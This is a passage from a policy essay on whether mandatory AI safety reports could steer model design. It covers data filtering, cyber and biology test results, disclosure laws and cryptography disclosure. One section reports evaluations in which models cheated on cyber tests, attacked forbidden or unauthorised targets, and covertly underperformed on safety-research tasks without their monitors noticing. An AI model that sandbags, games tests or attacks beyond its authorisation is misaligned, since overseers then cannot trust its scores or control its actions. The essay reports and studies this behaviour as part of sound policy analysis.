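OpenAI had policy and legal reasons to act on Astra. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even when only the company's staff use it. California could by then fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, and the European Commission had gained its enforcement powers five days before the August announcement. OpenAI might well have done the same without these laws, since it had taken similar steps voluntarily in 2025. The laws may matter more in a future case where following the framework would be expensive.

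### Almost nobody changed the design

A few developers have changed how they build models by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of language models that anyone can download, after filtering out some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reused the filter from its 2024 model GPT-4o, so this was an existing precaution rather than a response to a new result. OpenAI then trained a copy of the larger model to be as capable in biology as possible, and judged that even this copy fell short of OpenAI's High capability level.

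Some makers of specialised biology models have also filtered their training data. EvolutionaryScale left viruses and listed toxins out of the data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model it released in 2024. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that such filtering in open protein models was effective and selective but didn't necessarily withstand further training. This result is less encouraging than O'Brien and colleagues' finding for language models.

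The developers probably filtered these models' training data because the models can be downloaded. Anyone who downloads a model can remove the safeguards around it, so its developer has to rely on keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can add a classifier within weeks without changing the training data. How a company releases its models therefore seems to explain data filtering better than test results or reporting laws do.

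Developers of closed models have looked into filtering too. In August 2025 Anthropic described an experiment in which a data filter lowered a model's score on questions related to these weapons from 33.7 percent to 30.8 percent, where guessing would get 25 percent. The filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with little effect on its harmless abilities. The effect was much weaker than the one O'Brien and colleagues achieved in biology, and Anthropic presented the experiment as research rather than as the way it would train its next product.

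OpenAI changed the mix of Astra's training data, but describes this as a way to make the model better behaved and doesn't connect it with a dangerous-capability score. The public record contains no example of a developer changing a model's architecture in response to such a score. OpenAI did limit looping in Astra's network, but it did so to keep the model's reasoning readable.

Developers may be making changes they don't announce, since describing a data filter could help someone work around it. The period is also short, with only 16 months between Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra, and several of the responses above concern models released in the last few months. Still, developers built several new generations of models in that time, so they had opportunities to redesign, but the newer models were more capable in the areas developers were worried about.

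### A test that lasted one round

The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it hoped would challenge AI models for some time. Two models solved it on its first use. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had stronger defences than the one Mythos Preview completed in April, and that its designers hadn't planted a way in.

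Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost of a success fell from $429 for GPT-6 Astra to $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model with a long-run success rate of only about 74 percent could still succeed in 12 runs out of 12, but luck hardly explains the gap between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol.

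A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The network had automatic defences but no security staff watching it, and it was smaller than most companies' networks. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The result therefore establishes that the models can find their own way through a fairly well-defended network once they have a foothold, but not that they could do so unnoticed. It supports OpenAI's Critical rating, whose criteria include carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general instruction.

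A perfect score also makes a test less useful for the next model. If GPT-7 solves Zero Energy in every run, that result won't show whether it is slightly or vastly better than GPT-6.2 Astra, although time and cost will give some indication. Constantin (2026) had already described this problem in July in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*. Tomar's factory managers could compare their emissions with the previous year's because a tonne of carbon dioxide stays the same, whereas AI evaluators have to keep replacing their tests.

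### One model, many scores

When a test stops being informative, each organisation replaces it in its own way. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some answers had been in the training data, so it built a private version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. This was a sensible correction, but outsiders can't easily run a private test on a competitor's model.

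The choice of test makes an enormous difference to how dangerous Astra looks:

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, run by OpenAI | Turn known flaws into attacks | 100% |
| Zero Energy, run by the AI Security Institute | Take over a defended network | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| CyScenarioBench, run by Irregular | Carry out an attack from start to finish | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, hard level, run by Irregular | Find and exploit flaws in real systems | 39% |
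| ExploitGym, hardest problems, run by OpenAI | Solve unusually difficult attack problems | 1.3% |

These results can all be correct because the tasks differ. OpenAI, for example, chose the ExploitGym problems for their difficulty. A regulator could use the whole table, but a developer that picks its own tests can report only some rows. Comparing a model with an earlier one on the same test is more informative than any single percentage. Irregular found that success on CyScenarioBench rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for Astra.

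The same test can give different results depending on how much computing a model may use on each task, which evaluators usually cap. The AI Security Institute found that raising the cap changes a model's measured ability, how hard a task it can solve, and how fast AI seems to be improving. If one company stops each attempt after 10 million tokens and another allows 100 million, their scores aren't comparable, even if the questions are identical.

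Scores are also hard to compare over time within a single company. OpenAI warns that results from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with Astra's, because it has changed its questions, graders and policies. Anthropic adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy shortly before it assessed Mythos Preview, so it judged that model by a different process from the one it used for Claude Opus 4.

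### Biology scores and laboratory results

Written tests may overstate how much an AI model helps in a real laboratory. In results reported in 2025 for the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of practical laboratory problem-solving, OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8 percent of the questions correctly. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to match their own specialities.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either mid-2025 AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The models included one that had outscored virologists on a written test. Only 5.2 percent of the group with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the other group, and the difference was not significant.

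The trial can't rule out a useful effect, though. Those percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so one or two more successes would have changed the comparison. When Hong and colleagues pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models have also improved greatly since mid-2025.

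Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 rested partly on how well people could write a plan, which is a different skill from carrying one out. That doesn't make the decision wrong, since the company was acting on a risk it couldn't exclude. But a law with automatic penalties for high scores on written plans would rely on a measure whose link to the harm is still uncertain. A laboratory trial measures something closer to the harm, but it takes months, and developers had released stronger models by the time Hong and colleagues published theirs.

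### When the model distorts its own result

An AI model, unlike a tonne of solvent, can affect its own measurement. It can raise its score by cheating, for example by finding a stored answer instead of solving the problem. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators who read only the final scores would have missed it.

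A model can also score lower than it should. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform in a test when told to, without its monitors noticing. A report that OpenAI published in November 2026, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, is more worrying because it describes underperformance that nobody had asked for. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 16 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as research to make AI more capable, but only about 10 percent when OpenAI presented it as safety research. The model didn't say that it was doing worse work, and the company's monitors mostly missed it.

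The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no drop. These weren't dangerous-capability evaluations, but those evaluations test for the kind of help that models have learned to object to. With a similar drop, a true score of 16 would appear as 10, and a developer could conclude in good faith that its model was below a threshold.

Tests of how a model behaves are even more sensitive to this problem, since a model that recognises a test may behave well until the test ends. Two sets of tests of Astra gave opposite results. OpenAI gave its models very hard cyber problems and placed an easier but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden target in more than half of the attempts, and Astra never did. But the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026)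 found that Astra attacked unauthorised targets more often than either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

Both findings may be accurate. OpenAI's test used two planted targets of one kind, while the institute simulated a range of situations in which a model could tamper with software that other people rely on. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that finding no failures in its tests doesn't show that a model will behave reliably elsewhere. Someone who read only the company's results would still have concluded that Astra was more restrained than its predecessor in every respect.

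### The first reports under the new laws

Before the laws took effect, companies could publish their results late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first safety document for it about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and took about six weeks. Also in July, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only three of the seven companies it examined reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

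OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra by SB 53's release-day deadline, but it was already publishing most of its cards on time, so this is weak evidence that the law changed its behaviour. A fairer test would be whether slower companies have started publishing on time.

A model card published on time can still need correcting. OpenAI revised Astra's card several times in its first month, correcting health scores affected by a faulty setup, removing a confusing comparison chart and updating some of its alignment tests. Outside results came later. The AI Security Institute tested Astra for unauthorised attacks before its release but published the findings 25 days after it, and the Zero Energy results appeared almost three months after customers had started using the model.

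The first public dispute over compliance was about what a company's framework required, not whether its test results were accurate. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by any model at that level. OpenAI disagreed, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that could also work on their own for long periods. A law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to write those promises loosely, or to interpret them narrowly when a test result is inconvenient.

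Outsiders can judge only part of what developers now report, because much of it goes to officials in confidence. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report of anonymized, combined data on safety incidents, but the report will not cover the results of dangerous-capability evaluations.

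## What are the arguments for and against steering AI design through mandatory reports?

The case for using mandatory reports to steer AI design rests on five premises:

1. The reported score changes when the design changes.
2. Someone with power over the developer reacts to the score.
3. A safer design is available at a bearable cost.
4. Reports arrive before one design dominates.
5. The developer has no cheaper way to satisfy the rule.

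All five have to hold for the same design. If each independently had a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 17 percent. In practice they are connected. For example, a believable future limit gives officials a reason to react to a score and can also rule out the easy responses.

Some design choices affect test scores more than others. Filtering training data lowers biology scores, but keeping a model's reasoning readable barely changes its score on a capability test. Costs also vary, since filtering data is cheap while avoiding looped networks could be expensive. Developers can usually spend less by adding safeguards to a finished model or restricting who uses it than by redesigning it. The premises about who reacts and when also need closer examination.

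### Who reacts to an AI report?

Business customers have the most obvious leverage because they pay for the models, but few seem to read the reports. techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) describes a workshop that the British trade association held for sellers, buyers and lawyers. It reports that buyers rarely ask for model cards, which are developers' descriptions of a model and its tests, largely because most purchasing staff can't interpret them. One workshop is weak evidence, but *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds a similar lack of expertise among British defence buyers, who have more reason than most to care whether a model is secure.

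A buyer who understood the model card would still learn only part of what it needed to know. In *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, tairc points out that a model card can't establish how a model behaves once a public agency has added its own instructions, data sources and filters.

A deeper problem is that buyers seldom bear the danger, and more training wouldn't change that. A diner who ignores a restaurant's hygiene grade may fall ill, but a law firm that uses a model to draft contracts loses nothing if the same model could help a stranger spread a virus. Governments are an exception because they buy AI models and are also responsible for public safety.

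Investors have a reason to read the reports if a danger could lead to a lawsuit or a ban. In 2023, only 12 percent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index listed AI among the material risks in their yearly filings, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), but by 2025 the figure was 72 percent. The paper also cites American mines as a hopeful precedent, because injuries fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. The government was already publishing those records online, so putting them where investors and directors would see them seems to have mattered. But a mine can prevent injuries with better training and maintenance, without changing how it digs.

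Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, they would bear at most a fifth of it. *Whose Risks Count?* therefore distinguishes disclosing risks to the company from disclosing harm to other people, because that harm may never cost the company anything.

The market doesn't clearly reward candour either. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's largest companies, found that most don't publicly acknowledge any AI risks, and those that do get little credit and may attract criticism. Supporters of mandatory reports can cite this finding, because outsiders can't tell a careful company from a careless one when most companies are silent. The finding also suggests that investors currently do little with the information they get. Anthropic had published serious concerns about its own models before it went public in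 November 2026, and it still raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Insurers would study the scores closely if they had to pay for the damage. But they usually set prices from past claims, and there have been no claims for an epidemic that someone started with a model's help. Some insurers are avoiding AI risk altogether, so they can't reward safer designs with lower premiums. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

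Rival developers are a more promising audience. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that AI providers reduced the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made them public. For example, in 2018 researchers published an audit of products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Microsoft's product was wrong for about 21 percent of darker-skinned women, and IBM's for about 35 percent. When researchers repeated the test later that year, Microsoft's rate had fallen to under 2 percent and IBM's to about 17 percent. Amazon's product, which the first audit hadn't covered, had an error rate of 31 percent in the second test.

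This is the best AI precedent for public comparable scores, and it involved some design change, since Microsoft said it had expanded its training data. But customers also want accurate products, so the companies had a commercial reason to improve. Reducing what a model knows about viruses doesn't usually make it a better product, so developers would usually have less commercial reason to do it.

Rivals also copy each other's safety procedures. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar document in May 2024. But copying a procedure takes much less work than copying a design.

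Reports can also influence people inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that disclosure would assure board members and safety staff that the company takes the risks of its unreleased models seriously. The Indonesian factory ratings seem to have worked partly by informing managers. AI developers already run most of the tests themselves, so their engineers would learn less from mandatory reports than those managers did.

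### Officials have reacted most strongly

The clearest reaction to a dangerous-capability result came from the US government. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the administration had opposed most AI regulation until Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The White House then briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release. Its June executive order only set up a voluntary scheme, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. On 12 June the government also issued an export directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

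*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. The article compares the arrangement to a "secret regulatory regime". It also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but doesn't name them or give the reasons.

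Officials do react to results, at least when those results bear on national security. The known reactions changed a model's release date and who could use it, but there is no public sign that officials asked for a different design. Secrecy also means that if the government rejects a model because its reasoning is unreadable, only that model's developer can learn from the decision.

California and New York have been more cautious, and both settled for lighter laws than their legislatures first passed. According to CSIS, legislators also removed mandatory outside evaluation from both states' bills. Developers could therefore reasonably expect more reporting requirements, but they have less reason to expect a limit strict enough to justify an expensive redesign.

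### Is there still time to influence the design?

Bommasani and colleagues warn that the opportunity to govern AI well may not last. Their main example, the internet, also shows that early knowledge isn't enough. In 1976, twelve years before the Morris worm, an article in a computing journal documented 339 computer-related crimes from one year, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to improve security. Policymakers kept responding to individual incidents instead.

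AI models are in one way easier to change than the internet, because a developer can change its next model by itself. Internet protocols have to work across thousands of organisations, so no single organisation could replace the foundations alone. Bommasani and colleagues also note that AI developers can test their systems in isolation and have more control over how people use them, although they lose that control when people can download the models.

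Investment already favours one broad kind of system. In 2012 a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and researchers increasingly chose methods that ran well on such chips. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, suited these chips especially well because it can process all the words of a training text at once. Chipmakers then adapted their products to the Transformer. Nvidia added circuits for it to a chip announced in 2022, and in 2024 the start-up Etched announced one that could run only Transformers. The computer scientist Sara Hooker called this a "hardware lottery", in which an idea may win because it fits the available chips and software, even if it isn't the best.

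Such investment would seriously hinder a safer design that needed completely different chips. But developers could probably use the same chips and much of the same software to filter training data, preserve readable reasoning, build narrow models or train predictors without goals. Looped networks also run on those chips, so past spending on hardware doesn't protect readable reasoning from them.

Skills and customers may create more path dependence than chips do. Developers have spent years learning to train agents that write software and carry out long tasks, and their customers have reorganised work around those agents, which makes it especially hard to switch to predictors without goals. Filtering data requires no comparable change, so a report could still influence it.

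With readable reasoning, unusually, the safer design is the one the industry already uses. Researchers have built monitors that read text, and companies have staff who know how to investigate a model's written reasoning. A readability score would only have to keep developers using this design, which should be easier than getting them to switch. That may soon change if developers use loops more heavily and write software to make them run faster, because each improvement will make it more expensive to return to the ordinary Transformer. The case for urgent early measurement is therefore stronger here than for the other designs considered.

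### A high danger score can be an advertisement

Critics can object that a report will have the opposite effect if customers want what it measures. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level, it also said it would soon release the model broadly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing quickly while assuring governments that their models were safe. A danger score can help with both, because officials see a company that reports its risks, while a software firm that wants to find its own security flaws sees a product that is very good at finding them. Rival developers may also try to beat the score.

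It is hard to tell whether the rating attracted any customers, because they would have noticed Astra's abilities without it. But the objection is sound for cyberattack scores, which closely follow programming ability. It is weaker for scores that few customers want to be high, such as how often a model cheats or how much of its reasoning it leaves out. A regulator could require developers to publish those scores next to the capability score. A limit would also change the incentive, because a high score that delays a release does little to promote the model.

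### Publication and the cryptography dispute

A published result may also help attackers. Anthropic faced this problem twice in 2026 with cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, and made different choices. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks its researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so attackers gained little from publication.

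Later findings were more sensitive. Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing models they hadn't yet released when their researchers discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods used online, and both companies told the government. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies paused. On 2 December, the NSA urged an immediate move to newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that the weaknesses didn't affect the new standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

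Both sides of the dispute accept some secrecy but disagree about whether to slow the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser is a Turing Award winner who also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The companies cited her argument in their statement. The fear of theft supports a pause, because a spy can't steal an attack that nobody has worked out. That argument is good only if foreign researchers are far behind, and little public evidence settles whether they are.

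Dangerous-capability evaluations may create the hazard they measure, unlike older measurements such as counting a factory's solvent. For example, testing whether a model can break encryption may produce a working way to break it. Even a summary of the results can help an attacker by revealing that there is a weakness worth looking for.

The usual reply is to split the report by audience. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes publishing short summaries and sharing sensitive details only with trusted third parties. The companies did something similar in December, when they told the public enough to start replacing vulnerable systems and gave the government more detail.

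Splitting the report creates a problem because the developer decides what is too sensitive to publish. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds that a federal law OpenAI proposed in June has grounds for redaction "broad enough to absorb almost anything". An annual compliance audit wouldn't help much, since it wouldn't check whether the public report was complete. Khan recommends specifying which fields a report must contain, giving a regulator the full version in confidence, and appointing someone to settle disputes over redactions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill separate from the Illinois law that passed, includes a milder check. It would require developers to describe and justify each redaction where they safely could, and to keep the original for five years.

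### The wrong measure, or too much measuring

Regulators may also require the measures that are easiest to produce. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) summarises a British research institute's finding that governments often check whether an organisation has published principles or completed a risk assessment instead of measuring what happens in practice. Khan points out that two of the four dangers in OpenAI's proposal, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development, have no accepted measure. A law passed now would probably rely on biology and cyber tests because those exist. Developers could then improve their biology scores while their models became harder to supervise, much as happened with Europe's diesel cars.

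Bommasani and colleagues reply that governments should be ready to replace a measure, as well as adjust its threshold. This is sensible but slow, because under American law an agency that changes a binding rule normally has to consult the public and explain its reasons. Khan notes that Congress passed a law on reporting serious cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents count. But an agency that could revise its tests freely would be more open to influence from the companies that understand them best. These problems are a reason to start with a report that carries no penalty for a bad score, since the American fuel-economy label proved much easier to correct than the fleet limit.

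Reporting may also displace safety work. If 10 of a developer's 50 safety researchers spend a year preparing mandatory tests, a fifth of its safety effort that year goes to describing current models instead of designing better ones. The burden would be heaviest for start-ups. Khan compares audits and pre-release tests to a tollbooth that small companies reach when they try to join the leaders.

There are no good figures for how much research mandatory reporting displaces. The leading developers already run many of these tests, and the Illinois General Assembly bill would let them meet the publication duty with a system card they had written anyway. The extra work also depends on who does the testing. Khan suggests that, because there are only about five leading laboratories, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Time spent testing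 how well a monitor catches misbehaviour isn't wasted, because the results are useful to the people designing the next model.

### Developers outside the boundary

A national law can't reach everyone who might build a dangerous model. Anthropic and OpenAI made this point in December when they wrote that American labs "are not the only research labs". If reporting pushed American companies towards slower or more expensive designs, customers might switch to foreign models, which would move the danger abroad.

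An AI developer would find it harder than a Bitcoin miner to escape the rules by moving abroad, because it wants customers in large markets and the EU's rules apply to anyone who sells there. But a company that gives its model away online has less to lose by staying out of those markets. Foreign developers might also adopt safer designs voluntarily if these had few drawbacks and the leading developers published their methods. That is plausible for filtering data but much less so for giving up looped networks.

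Even the developers within reach of a mandate differ in how much they promise to share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the voluntary policies of 12 developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI each scored 75 percent on one measure of transparency. Seven of the 12 scored 25 percent or less on sharing information about dangers with governments and other companies. A mandatory report could at least bring the weaker companies up to the standard of the stronger ones.

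The Trump administration objects more broadly. According to CSIS, its AI plan calls for removing "red tape and onerous regulation" so that the United States can win a technological race with China. On this view, if a safety rule made America lose its lead, less careful developers could take it. Bommasani and colleagues, who describe their approach as "trust but verify", answer that public information about risks can support both innovation and public trust.

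Their answer is convincing for a light reporting duty, but less so for one meant to steer design. A report that costs developers almost nothing will rarely persuade them to give up a cheaper and more capable design. If it does, they end up with a more expensive and less capable one, and the duty's supporters have to argue that the added safety is worth it.

### Four kinds of rule

| Rule | Who can act on the report | Likely effect on design | Cheapest response |
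|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential scores | Officials | Small, unless they can restrict the model | File the report and change nothing |
| Public comparable scores | Rivals, buyers, investors and officials | Moderate where a good score also helps sales | Train for the test |
| Reports of design facts | Officials, and researchers if published | Small alone, but hard to satisfy with a filter | Describe the design vaguely |
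| Scores tied to a future limit | A regulator | Largest, if developers believe the limit will come | Game the test or lobby against the limit |

An invented example shows how these rules would affect the same decision. A developer's next model will answer 85 of 100 virology questions correctly if the developer trains it on all the data, and 40 if the developer filters the data first. Filtering would cost $10 million, including the value of some legitimate biology knowledge the model would lose. A classifier that blocks dangerous questions in the finished product would cost $2 million. Officials require a test with all safeguards off, so the classifier wouldn't change the reported score.

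If the score is confidential, the developer will probably buy the classifier, report 85 and explain that the product is protected. It will filter the data only if officials press it to. If every developer has to publish a score on the same test and its rivals get 40, filtering is worthwhile if matching their apparent safety is worth more than the extra $8 million. The evidence on buyers and investors suggests that matching them often won't be worth that much. If the law instead bars models from scoring above 50 from 2028, the developer has to filter the data or remove the knowledge some other way, and it has a reason to start before then.

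The same limit would work badly for cyberattacks, because a developer might have to make its model worse at programming to meet it. For cyberattacks, it would work better to require reports of design facts, such as whether a developer filtered its training data or how much its network can reason without writing anything down.

Requiring companies to report design facts also has drawbacks. These facts are often trade secrets, and publishing them could teach competitors how to build a cheaper but harder-to-supervise network. Officials could receive the details in confidence and publish only broad categories, but they would still need to know which facts matter, and a list written in 2026 might describe designs that nobody uses by 2029. A company that reports heavy use of loops also has no reason to stop unless somebody objects.

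A future limit gives developers the strongest reason to change, but only if they find it credible. OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed very different versions. OpenAI's plan would require a federal evaluation before release, but Khan explains that the evaluator couldn't block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later and modeled on aviation safety, would let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed. The Illinois General Assembly bill would go further in one respect by combining published test summaries with a ban on using or releasing any model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. But it doesn't define "unreasonable" as a score, so a designer couldn't know in advance what to aim for.

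A precise limit requires a reliable test, which takes years to develop. Lawmakers could therefore require reports first and set a date for the limit, as Congress did with fuel economy. The order also matters for OpenAI's plan to replace existing state laws with a federal one that relies on tests CAISI hasn't yet developed. Khan warns that if Congress cancelled the state laws before those tests were ready, developers could spend years under a federal system that didn't yet work, with no state reporting duties.
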